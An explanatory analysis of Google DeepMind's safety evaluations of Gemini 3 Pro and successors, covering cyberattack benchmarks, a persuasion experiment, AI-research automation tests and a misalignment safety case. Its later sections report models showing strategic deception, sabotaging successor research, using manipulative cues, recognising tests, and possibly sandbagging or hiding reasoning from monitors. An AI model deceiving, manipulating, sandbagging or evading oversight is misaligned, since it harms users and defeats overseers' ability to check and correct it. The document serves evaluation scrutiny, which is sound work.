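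Google DeepMind staff chose which skills to test by studying what attackers spend money on. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) identified seven common types of attack from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and Google's files on real incidents. They proposed tracking how AI changes the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

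They then chose thirteen very damaging attacks since 2010 and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what each phase would cost to repeat, assuming a specialist of median skill at Google did the work without AI. The researchers priced the working days at a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total.

| Phase of the attack | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
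|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Pursuing the final objective | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

The cost estimates are rough. One attack, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, raised the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000. The estimates also assume that the attacker is a Google specialist, and a less skilled criminal may be unable to complete a phase that is cheap for a specialist.

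To test the bottleneck skills, the researchers used 50 challenges from the security company Pattern Labs. The challenges had never been published, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Two are trivial, 8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard. The 48 challenges in Google's Gemini 2.5 documents appear to be the same set without the two trivial ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model in the study, solved 11 of the 50, including one of the hard ones.

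Each of these challenges covers a single task from an attack, and Google expected them to become too easy for models soon. The Gemini 3 Pro report introduced 13 more, developed with the same outside company. Each simulates a whole attack, with several stages that the model has to complete in order. The 13 cover all seven types of attack from the study, an average of fewer than two per type. Google also retired its older hacking suite because it added little to what the key skills benchmark already measured.

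### What counts as a solved challenge

The model works inside a program that makes it review its plan and then take one action at a time, such as running a command or searching the web. It succeeds if it retrieves the hidden information before it runs out of steps. Google runs each challenge 10 to 200 times, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds.

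"11 of 12" therefore means that Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at least once on 11 challenges. Google did not publish success rates for individual challenges, so readers cannot tell whether the model solved a given challenge every time or only once in 75 attempts.

The rule makes it easier for the model to succeed, which makes sense in a test meant to give early warning. An attacker who can keep trying in private needs only one success. But against a real organisation, repeated failures may alert the defenders, so a model that succeeds once in 75 attempts would be much less useful.

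### The scores

Google reported that the final version of Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts. Google's experts examined the transcripts and concluded that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, so Google counted them. This was the cautious choice, because a higher score makes an alert more likely. Without them, the score would be 9 of 12. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had met the alert threshold in August with 4 of 12, so the shortcuts probably made no difference to the alert, unless Google had raised the threshold since.

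Rodriguez and colleagues reported Gemini 2.0 Flash's results by skill, and its success rate ranged from 40% at staying hidden to about 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. Google reported Gemini 3 Pro's results only by difficulty, so readers cannot tell which skill the one unsolved challenge tests, or whether the model is equally strong in all skills.

Google DeepMind's Deep Think card of August 2025 placed that model below the critical level because it struggled with the harder challenges, which the card called "representative of real-world scenarios". Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of those 12 challenges, so Google could no longer rely on that argument. It instead cited "preliminary results" on the newer challenges, which showed that the model could not complete any of the 13 from start to finish.

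Replacing a test that models have outgrown with a harder one is good practice, and Google had the harder one ready in time. But Google didn't say what score on the 13 newer challenges would have put a model at the critical level. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether those challenges could have changed the verdict or whether Google would have looked for a harder test again.

### Why the scores of different models are not like for like

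Suppose each attempt at a challenge succeeds with probability p. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of solving the challenge is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table applies this formula to the attempt counts Google disclosed.

| Attempts | Model | Chance if p = 0.5% | Chance if p = 2% | Chance if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gemini 2.0 models (fewest) | 5% | 18% | 40% |
| 50 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, hard challenges | 22% | 64% | 92% |
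| 75 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 78% | 98% |
| 100 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 87% | 99% |
| 200 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 98% | Over 99% |

The number of attempts matters most on challenges that a model rarely solves, which for most of these models are the hard ones. A hypothetical model with a 2% chance per attempt on seven of the 12 hard challenges, and no chance on the other five, would solve an average of 4.5 with 50 attempts each and 6.1 with 100. Its score would also vary by about one challenge from one run of the test to the next, just by chance.

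This probably explains some of the confusion over the Gemini 2.5 scores. In August, Google reported a score of 4 of 12 for Deep Think, with 50 attempts at each hard challenge. In November it reported 6 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 models, with 100 attempts for Pro and 200 for Flash. The challenges had changed too. Google had also reported 6 of 12 for Pro in the June technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, but with a different number of attempts and before it made some of the challenges harder.

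Extra attempts do not explain the rise from 6 to 11, because Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100. Google wrote that Gemini 3 Pro had benefited from "increased attempt budgets", but by its own figures this is true only in comparison with Deep Think and the Gemini 2.0 models.

Google also gave Gemini 3 Pro a web search tool, a tool for reading long files on Linux systems and a Python tool on Windows systems, none of which the earlier models had. It raised the step limit, which had been 40 for every other model, but did not publish the new limit. Google acknowledged that these changes prevent a "strict apples-to-apples comparison" and said that it cared more about measuring the newest model accurately.

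That is the right priority for a safety test, since attackers will also give a model the best tools they have. But it means some of the five extra challenges may be due to the tools. Google could have found out how many by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the same tools, but it reported no such test.

### What 0 of 13 can rule out

A model that solves none of 13 challenges could still be fairly capable. If it could complete a share x of all attacks like these, it would fail all 13 with probability (1 − x)^13. For x = 10%, that probability is 25%. It falls to 5% when x reaches about 21%, so at 95% confidence the result is compatible with a true success rate up to that level.

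The calculation treats the 13 challenges as a random sample of the attacks Google is worried about. Google and its contractor designed the challenges, which may be harder or easier than a typical attack on a real network. A larger set would narrow the range. If the model had solved none of 60 challenges, for example, the upper limit would be about 5%.

The result is stronger evidence about the 13 challenges themselves. Google did not say how many attempts it made at each, but if it made the usual 75, Gemini 3 Pro failed all 975 attempts. Its average chance of success per attempt would then be at most about 0.3%.

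A faulty test can also produce a score of zero. Google read sample transcripts from each risk area and used Gemini to search them for 12 kinds of failure, including errors from the test environment. It also ran automated checks for deliberate underperformance and found none. Google did not say whether the samples included transcripts from the newer challenges, or whether the model's safety training and filters were active during the hacking tests.

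Google also did not report how far the model got. A model that completes four of five stages would be far more useful to an attacker than one that completes none, but both score zero.

### From "no complete attack" to "not enough help"

The critical level concerns help to attackers, so Google's argument also assumes that a model that cannot complete an attack alone cannot help a person enough to reach that level. Google did not state or defend this assumption.

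Google DeepMind's reasons for using the benchmark weaken its case that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the critical level. It wrote in the Gemini 3 Pro report that "full or partial automation" of the key skills is how AI could make sophisticated attacks cheaper. If partial automation is enough, a model could make attacks cheaper without being able to finish one.

The 2025 study estimates that reconnaissance and preparing the tools account for about 55% of the cost of an average attack. A model that took over both completely would cut the cost by more than half, even if it failed at every later stage and so completed no attack by itself. Nobody has shown that Gemini 3 Pro can do this, and solving set exercises in a skill falls far short of taking over a whole phase of a real attack. However, its score of 0 out of 13 does not rule out that it can.

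The inference would have been stronger under the definition Google used until September 2025, which required a tenfold cut in cost. By the same estimates, a model would have to take over the five most expensive phases completely to save 90%, and a model that could do that would probably complete at least some of the 13 attacks. After Google dropped the factor of ten, the saving required became a matter of judgement, so failing to complete an attack became weaker evidence that a model was below the critical level.

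A person can also make up for a model's unreliability. In another invented example, an attack has four stages, and the model has a 2% chance of completing each stage on a given try. If it works alone and must complete all four in one run, it succeeds about once in six million runs, so 75 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If a person instead saves the progress after each stage and lets the model try the next one up to 75 times, the model has a 78% chance of completing each stage and a 37% chance of completing all four. The example ignores defenders who notice the failures, and a good agent can also retry a stage within a single run. Still, the same model would score zero on Google's test but be a real help to the person.

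There is still a reasonable case for Google's conclusion. The hardest part of an attack for weaker groups may be linking its stages, which the newer challenges test. Well-funded state groups may already have the people they need for each separate task, so saving them money may not lead to many more attacks. If both are true, a model that can do the separate tasks but cannot connect them adds little harm. Google was in a good position to make this argument because it had estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate, but it published neither the estimates nor the argument.

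### Expert review

Google used the challenges as a proxy for uplift, reasoning that high-impact attacks depend on the key skills and that AI makes attacks cheaper by automating those skills. The proxy works well when scores are low, since a model that fails professional-level exercises in every skill is unlikely to save a professional much work. At a score of 11 out of 12, it is less reliable and may overstate uplift, because an exercise has a known solution and usually a single target, while a real company has a complex network. It may also understate uplift, because no human expert steers the model in these tests.

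Cybersecurity experts review the results and decide whether the model has reached the critical level, so the scores alone do not determine the answer. Google DeepMind said in the Deep Think card that the experts also look at individual attempts, so they could have seen how close Gemini 3 Pro came to finishing the newer challenges. Google did not say how many experts took part, whether any came from outside the company, what would have changed their minds or whether any disagreed.

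Some reliance on judgement is hard to avoid. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds for advanced cyber risks "can be challenging". But the experts could have shown more of their reasoning. Google wrote that its tests are meant to indicate the average cost reduction attackers should expect from the model. Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed calculating a "cost differential score" from measures such as time to completion, success rate and the expertise an attacker still needs. Google published neither such a score nor a rough estimate of the cost reduction for Gemini 3 Pro.

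*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends that evaluations make similar disclosures. These include the bottleneck that the model weakens, the resulting change in speed, scale or required expertise, and the human work that remains. The Gemini 3 Pro report identifies the skills that Google tested, but for the other items it gives only scores.

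Google kept safeguards against hacking misuse on the model as a precaution, and judged that they "substantially reduce the risk posed". They are meant to make Gemini 3 Pro refuse concrete help with an attack but still answer general security questions when the answer is easy to find online. Google gave no figures for how often the safeguards fail.

### Outside testers and the missing trial

Google's outside testers came closer to measuring how much the model could help attackers. They built tasks around situations where a model could increase an attacker's abilities, and compared Gemini 3 Pro with people. The model was faster than people at some tasks, such as well-defined tool use and basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code). It did better on easy tasks than on hard ones.

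Google called these findings consistent with its own, but it gave no times, scores or number of tasks, and did not name the testers. The finding about speed also concerns a kind of help that neither set of challenges measures. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguished attackers who gain new abilities from those who do the same things faster or against more targets, and concluded that the AI of early 2025 mostly offered speed and scale. Google's scores count successes, however long they take, so a model that halved the time of every task might score no higher.

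The most direct test would be a controlled trial with human participants, like the laboratory trial Google cited for weapons, but Google reported no such trial for hacking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that describes such trials as a way to quantify uplift. Security professionals and less experienced hackers could each attempt attacks like Google's 13 simulated ones, with access to the model assigned at random. The trial would measure how many more stages each group completed with Gemini 3 Pro and how much time it saved them.

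## How did the Gemini 3 Pro report judge manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment?

Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below the critical level in all three areas. For manipulation, it relied on an online experiment in which the model changed people's views more than flashcards did, but not measurably more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. For automated AI research, it used five engineering tasks on which the model, on average, matched a human-written solution. For misalignment, it argued that a model would struggle to do severe harm on purpose if it is bad at hiding its actions and understanding its own situation. Google's researchers had already published that argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and outside reviewers later examined it claim by claim.

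### The manipulation experiment

Google added manipulation to the framework in September 2025, so its documents on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think contain no verdict on it. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Google called both the level and its assessment exploratory.

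Google DeepMind distinguishes the harm of bypassing someone's reasoning from the harm that may result, such as financial loss, injury or damage to democracy. Its framework covers only the resulting harm, so Google counted how often the model tried to manipulate people but based its verdict mainly on how far the model succeeded.

Google recruited 610 people in Britain through Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies. It showed 189 of them flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. The other 421 discussed the topic with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a given position and had a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Participants rated the direction and strength of their opinion before and after. Google also measured their willingness to donate to a related cause or sign a petition. An ethics committee inside Google DeepMind, staffed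 and chaired by outside academics, approved the study.

The chatbots beat the flashcards by a statistically significant margin on most measures. Google found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote that the results "did not near alert thresholds" but did not say what the thresholds were.

Google expressed the effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card published three months later, gives 3.6 as the largest ratio for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20% of the flashcard readers had changed their minds, for example, a ratio of 3.6 would mean that 47% of the people who talked to the chatbot did. Many people would call that a substantial change. The definition also requires severe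 harm, so 3.6 may well be far below the level, but readers can't tell how far.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

A result is not significant when chance alone could plausibly have produced it. This can happen when two models are equally persuasive, or when the study is too small to detect a difference between them.

Google's chart caption doesn't make clear whether the 421 people were split between the two models, about 210 each, or whether each model had 421. The table shows how often a study of either size would detect a real improvement, using invented success rates and the usual 5% significance threshold.

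| Older model's success rate | Newer model's success rate | Chance of detection, 210 people per model | Chance of detection, 421 people per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 18% | 31% |
| 40% | 50% | 54% | 83% |
| 40% | 55% | 88% | 99% |

A study like this would probably detect a very large jump, but it could easily miss an improvement of five percentage points. Google could have reported the largest improvement compatible with its data, which would have been much more informative than reporting no statistically significant difference.

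Gemini 3 Pro's similarity to Gemini 2.5 Pro also does not show that either model is safe, because Google had never published a verdict on manipulation for the older one.

### More manipulative cues

In a separate automated test, Google had one chatbot play a user facing a decision while Gemini 3 Pro gave advice. Google also searched the conversations from the human study for manipulative cues. Gemini 3 Pro used these cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade the user and when told only to help the user decide. Google wrote that it "did not see evidence" that this made the model more effective.

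A later and much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), gives some support for treating the two separately. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments and found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether the model changed people's minds. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, but they published their test materials, so others can repeat the work.

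The increase still matters to ordinary users, because it also appeared when nobody had asked the model to persuade anyone. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, because it is an attempt to get around their judgement. Version 3.0 of the framework has no level for that kind of harm, so a model could manipulate people more and more often without coming closer to the threshold.

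Google's outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. This shows how readily the model produces such material, but not how well it would persuade a reader.

### How close was the experiment to high stakes?

The participants had agreed to take part in a study, talked to the model briefly and risked little, so their position was very different from that of a fraud victim or a voter in a tense election. Google could not have closed this gap completely because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm to measure it. Akbulut's team instead used small harms as an indicator and argued that these could add up across a society.

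The gap could make the result overstate or understate the chatbot's real influence. People in a study may pay more attention to a chatbot than they would at home, where they could close the window. But a real manipulator could return for weeks and use personal information about the target. The flashcards are also a weak baseline, since someone without AI could hire people to do the persuading. A comparison with human persuaders would better show how much AI adds.

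Akbulut and colleagues covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Results differed by topic and country, and the researchers warned that findings from one region may not apply to another. Google had based its November judgment only on a British sample.

The later paper also renamed the main measure from "manipulative efficacy", the term Google used in November, to "persuasive efficacy", because people may have changed their minds in response to good arguments as well as tricks. The new name is more accurate. For the same reason, the 3.6 may overstate the effect of manipulation.

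### RE-Bench and full automation

For automated AI research, Google again used five of the seven RE-Bench tasks to estimate what a user could achieve with 32 hours of model time. It ran Gemini 3 Pro 24 times on each task, for up to two hours per run, then repeatedly drew 16 of those runs at random and kept the best score from each draw. For one task, Google averaged all the runs instead, because the model cannot see its score on that task and so could not pick out its best attempt.

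As with the hacking challenges, the best of many attempts is a poor measure of how reliable the model is. A model that matches the human solution in one attempt out of ten has an 81% chance of matching it at least once in 16 attempts.

Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the other three. Google called the overall result "substantially below the alert threshold". The text of the November report gives no average, but the February card lists it as 1.04, compared with the 0.96 that Google DeepMind reported for Deep Think in August. A score of 1 represents a good human-written solution, so the model that Google placed substantially below the threshold matched the human solutions on average.

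Both statements can be true, because Google set its threshold above human performance. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the conclusion about automation is well supported, since matching people on short tasks does not show that a model can choose a research direction or manage a project for months. But Google did not publish the threshold, so readers can't judge whether "substantially below" means a score of 1.5 or 5.

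### Does a low automation score rule out faster progress?

Under version 3.0, a model reaches the acceleration level only by having already sped up AI progress substantially. Google argued that RE-Bench covers a narrow part of what researchers do, so a model that scores low on it is unlikely to speed up progress much. Because Gemini 3 Pro was below the warning threshold for automation, Google concluded that it was "not yet capable" of substantial acceleration.

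The first problem is that the score was low only relative to Google's threshold. Matching people on simple tasks is no reason to doubt that a model could speed up harder work, as failing at them would be, so the argument has to depend on how much of a researcher's time such tasks take up.

In a hypothetical team, engineering work of this kind takes 40% of the time, and AI makes it five times as fast. The engineering then takes 8% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, so the team works about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI made the engineering instant, the team would work only about 1.7 times as fast. Speeding up less than half of a team's work cannot double its pace. Google used doubling as its example of a substantial acceleration but later dropped the figure, so whether 1.5 times is "substantial" is now a matter of judgement. A model could therefore reach the acceleration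 level without automating any team's work.

The second problem is that a new model has had little time to change the pace of AI progress, so "not reached" is almost certain to be true at release and is weak evidence about the model's abilities. Evidence for a later verdict would have to come from the model's use, and it would be hard to interpret because the pace of progress also depends on computing power and the number of researchers. Google reported no such evidence for Gemini 3 Pro.

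Google also became more certain without better evidence. In August, when the definition still covered models that were merely able to speed up progress, it answered "Likely no" for Deep Think, which had scored 0.96. In November it answered "No" for Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 1.04 on the same test. Google had narrowed the definition by then, which justifies the firmer answer, but it defended that answer with a claim about the model's capabilities that had become harder to support.

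Outside testers examined a related danger, that a model might secretly sabotage research on its successors. Gemini 3 Pro was better at such sabotage than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complicated, multi-step attempts. The testers thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe this way on its own, and Google's specialists agreed.

### Misalignment and the argument from inability

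A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Google's two "instrumental reasoning levels" for this risk concern whether a model could use stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. Gemini 3 Pro solved 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges.

Deep Think had received the same two scores in August. By then Google had dropped a fifth stealth challenge that earlier models could solve, so 1 of 4 is probably equivalent to the 2 of 5 it reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and expected the final version to perform similarly. Google did not say what score would have changed its verdict and set no rule about acceptable risk for these levels, so the result had no formal effect on the release.

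Outside testers placed Gemini 3 Pro in situations where it could gain something through deception or sabotage, and reported "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's specialists accepted that this could affect users in rare cases. But they judged severe harm "very unlikely" because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness.

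So Google did not claim that Gemini 3 Pro would never deceive anyone. It claimed that the model was not good enough at deception for this to be very dangerous. The full reasoning comes from a safety case that Mary Phuong and other Google DeepMind researchers published for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. Its claims are as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
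2. It needs that much stealth because ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, and AI will face oversight at least as strong.
3. The tests measure the stealth and situational awareness that matter in real use.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than humans on the stealth tests and failed most of the situational awareness tests.
5. It therefore lacks at least one of the two abilities and could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

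An argument of this form has a practical advantage because a model's abilities can be tested, while nobody knows how to prove that it has good intentions.

### What the outside reviewers objected to

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety case using a method that engineers use for safety-critical systems. Their six-person team spent about four months of working time on the review, with little contact with Google. They praised the safety case as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weak points, but could not tell whether Google had used it in a release decision or meant it only as research.

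Their most important objection is to the claim about oversight. They found no threat modelling or worked examples behind it, only a short comparison with human employees. They cited two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. In both cases one bad change got through ordinary checks without exceptional stealth.

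The CrowdStrike case is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as the economic threshold for severe harm after finding no threshold in the safety case. Both cases were also accidents. Companies approve so many changes that it is not surprising when a disastrous one occasionally slips through. A model trying to cause harm would have to get a particular harmful change approved, which may be harder. Still, if a careless change can do this much damage, it is not obvious that a deliberate one would require the skill of the best human saboteurs.

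The reviewers also doubted that overseeing AI is like overseeing staff. A model can work faster than people can check, and many copies of it may make the same mistake at once. People checking its work get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right. Google may also use AI to write the software that monitors a later model, so a model could sabotage the oversight. Phuong and colleagues had acknowledged several of these differences but still expected their conclusion to hold in the near future. The reviewers wanted to know how large the remaining risk was and why it was acceptable.

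Phuong and colleagues cited expert consensus that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers read the sources and concluded that they show situational awareness matters, but not the minimum level required. They added that a model may not need to work out its situation if the prompt, its memory or the documents it can open already describe that situation. Testing the model alone could then underestimate a system that has all of these.

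The reviewers found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do well on Google's own tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. Nine of the eleven situational awareness challenges test essentially the same ability, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth challenges gave the argument meaningful support.

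Other objections depend on how strict a standard one accepts. The reviewers argued that testing a model from the outside can never give enough assurance for a system that might cause severe harm. Engineers in other industries may aim for failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and they also examine how a company develops and updates its product. Almost no evidence about today's AI models would meet that standard. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field, and they did not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

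Their criticism weakens the "could not" in the safety case more than it weakens the "very unlikely" that Google wrote in November. A model that does badly on most stealth tests is probably less dangerous than one that does well, even if the tests are narrow. But how much less dangerous depends on how good the oversight is, and Google did not describe the oversight that Gemini 3 Pro would face.

### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro

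Phuong and colleagues expected their safety case to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors for about four months. Google released Gemini 3 Pro six months later. It reran the tests but reused the claim about what severe harm requires, so the reviewers' objections to that claim apply equally to the newer model.

The safety case also concerned models that Google uses internally, where the company controls the tools and the monitoring. In November, Google used the same reasoning to judge a model it was about to release to the public, where customers choose the tools and decide how closely to monitor the model. The argument may still hold, because a customer's system is usually a less attractive target than Google's own, but Google did not justify extending it.

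The reviewers also pointed out that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth make a model a more useful assistant. Developers are therefore working to add abilities that the safety case assumes are absent, so regular testing is essential. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state which test results would invalidate it.

### Signs that the model recognised the tests

An argument from inability fails if the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, gives it an opportunity to sandbag but not necessarily a reason to.

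Google ran automated checks for sandbagging and also read transcripts by hand from its tests of machine-learning research and misalignment. It found "a number of transcripts" in which Gemini 3 Pro clearly recognised that it was a language model in an artificial environment. In some, the model reasoned that a task was probably a test. In another, it noticed an inconsistent timestamp, attributed it to the simulation and continued.

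Google also looked at outputs from the later stages of training and found at least one clear case where the model wrote that it strongly suspected a long conversation was meant to check whether it remembered the first instruction. When tasks seemed impossible, the model sometimes expressed frustration, and in one case wrote, "My trust in reality is fading". Google noted that a model may be more likely to sandbag if it recognises oversight during training, and said it would keep monitoring for this.

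Google treated all this as a check on whether its tests had worked. Since it found no example of sandbagging, it left the scores and verdicts as they were. That is reasonable if its checks would have caught sandbagging, but Google did not say how many transcripts its staff had read or in what share of them the model recognised a test. It also reported no trial of the checks on a model trained to sandbag, which could have shown how often they succeed.

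In one transcript, the model's instructions gave it a secret goal. It considered whether to "sandbag" by dropping that goal, but decided to continue. This is consistent with Google's statement that it found no sandbagging.

According to Barrett and colleagues, Google's researchers describe situational awareness as knowing facts about language models and their surroundings, using those facts, and seeking out new ones. The tests mostly measure whether a model acts on what it notices. The transcripts clearly show that Gemini 3 Pro had some of this knowledge, so its score of 3 of 11 is better evidence that it rarely acted on its situation than that it failed to understand it. The report concludes that the model lacks situational awareness and, only a few pages away, includes transcripts that show some of it, but Google did not discuss this tension.

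### Reading the model's reasoning

Checking transcripts for sandbagging helps only if people can follow the model's written reasoning and that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Google examined both conditions in an addendum to the misalignment section, where staff read examples and used two automated measures from earlier research. By the automated measures, 99.98% of transcripts were comprehensible and 99.85% were informative about the model's answer, no worse than for the previous generation.

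Google also described how it trained the model's reasoning. If developers reward a model for thoughts that look harmless, it may learn to write harmless thoughts and reason in some other way. Google said that, with minor exceptions, it computed rewards without looking at the thoughts, apart from a length penalty that teaches the model to reason efficiently. It concluded that the written reasoning accurately reflects the model's real reasoning "for tasks where reasoning is necessary".

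This is some of the most useful evidence in the report, because it gives both a measurement and a reason to trust the transcripts. But the two percentages are averages, and Google did not say which tasks they cover. The averages would barely change if a model hid its reasoning only in the rare cases where it had something to hide. The only complete example Google printed is a puzzle about which animals swim better than they fly, which gives a model nothing to hide.

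Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below the first level because of its test scores, and for the second it wrote only that the threshold is "strictly higher". It did not use the readability results for either verdict, though they could have directly supported the second. That level is about whether a model could undermine human control while people monitor its outputs, including its reasoning, and readable reasoning makes that harder.

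The report did use them to support monitoring, which the framework relies on for models that do reach a level. The phrase "where reasoning is necessary" is an important limit on that monitoring. A monitor can read the model's reasoning when a task is hard enough that the model has to work through it in writing, but if the model can deceive someone without working anything out first, the written reasoning may contain no sign of it.

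## How do the documents on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon compare?

Google documented Gemini 3.1 Pro in a nine-page model card in February 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon in a 217-page report in October. In the card, Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below every critical level and gave brief reasons. In the report, it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for hacking and biological weapons. Google had revised its framework between the two documents, so it had to show more for Argon than for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

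### What Google argued in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives three of its nine pages to frontier safety. Google ran a full evaluation and concentrated on Deep Think mode, which the Gemini 3 Pro card covered in one sentence. Google found that the model was below every alert threshold except the one for hacking.

Google's description of the models' weapons information became more worrying, but its verdict stayed the same. In November it wrote that Gemini 3 Pro gave "accurate and occasionally actionable" information. In February it called Gemini 3.1 Pro's information "highly accurate and actionable", but kept the model below the level because its instructions for critical stages of an attack were still not new, complete or detailed enough. Google published no scores, expert ratings or comparisons with the internet for those stages.

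Google ran extra hacking tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro because Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold. It reported "an increase in cyber capabilities" but no scores. Google had placed Gemini 3 Pro below the critical level because it completed none of 13 simulated attacks, although it solved 11 of the 12 hardest single exercises. Readers of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card can't tell whether that argument still holds. It does if the new model only solved the same exercises more reliably, but Google needed a new argument if the model completed even one of the 13 attacks.

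Google gave a better reason for not worrying about Deep Think mode. The model did "considerably worse" at hacking in that mode once Google accounted for the cost of computing, and it seemed no more capable even with a lot of computing. This makes sense if Deep Think uses more computing on each attempt, because an attacker with a fixed budget then gets fewer attempts.

On RE-Bench, the model averaged 1.27, against 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task it cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the 94 seconds the human-written solution took. Google said the average was still under the alert threshold but again did not publish the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model is to it. Google's reported averages have risen from 0.73 to 0.96, 1.04 and 1.27 in less than a year. Deep Think may explain part of the latest rise, since Google did not say whether it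 also used that mode for the 1.04.

For manipulation, the largest odds ratio Google reported was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. For misalignment, Google found the model about as good at stealth as Gemini 3 Pro but stronger at situational awareness. The model succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no other model had solved consistently. Google still placed it under the alert threshold because its results on the other challenges were "inconsistent".

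That reason is weak if outside reviewers were right that nine of the eleven challenges test nearly the same ability. Google could have made a stronger argument from the stealth results. Its safety case holds as long as a model lacks either of the two abilities, and Gemini 3 Pro had solved only 1 of 4 stealth challenges.

Google referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for ten subjects, including training data, known limitations and safety policies, and to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details of the frontier safety tests and safeguards. That report came out three months before the new model, so it can describe Google's methods but not the new model's results.

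### Which later Gemini 3 models got a report

The July 2026 copy of Google DeepMind's safety page lists a safety report for Gemini 3 Pro and no other model. By then Google DeepMind had also released Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, and it published model cards for all three. The copy predates 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, whose cards are dated 13 August and 2 September. Some of the smaller models' cards also rely on earlier ones. For example, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's limitations and the approach to safety testing.

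Google's rules allow this because they require a new full assessment only when a later version of a model has improved materially. Version 3.1 of the framework treats several versions as one model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. The improvement must also be large enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk, which Google can check with a "light-weight" set of tests. To tell whether a Flash model needed a full assessment, outsiders would have to know which training run it came from and how much it had improved.

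### What version 3.1 requires Google to establish

The tracked levels in version 3.1 create a middle category between models below every threshold and models that need a safety case. Google set one for weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. When a model reaches a tracked level, Google must assess its residual risk, meaning the danger that remains after safeguards. A low capability score is no longer enough for such a model, because Google also has to show that the safeguards work.

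The stealth level resembles the lower of the two older misalignment levels, but Google must now periodically assess the risk from any model that reaches it. The assessments must cover sensitive uses inside the company, such as building security systems or automating AI research.

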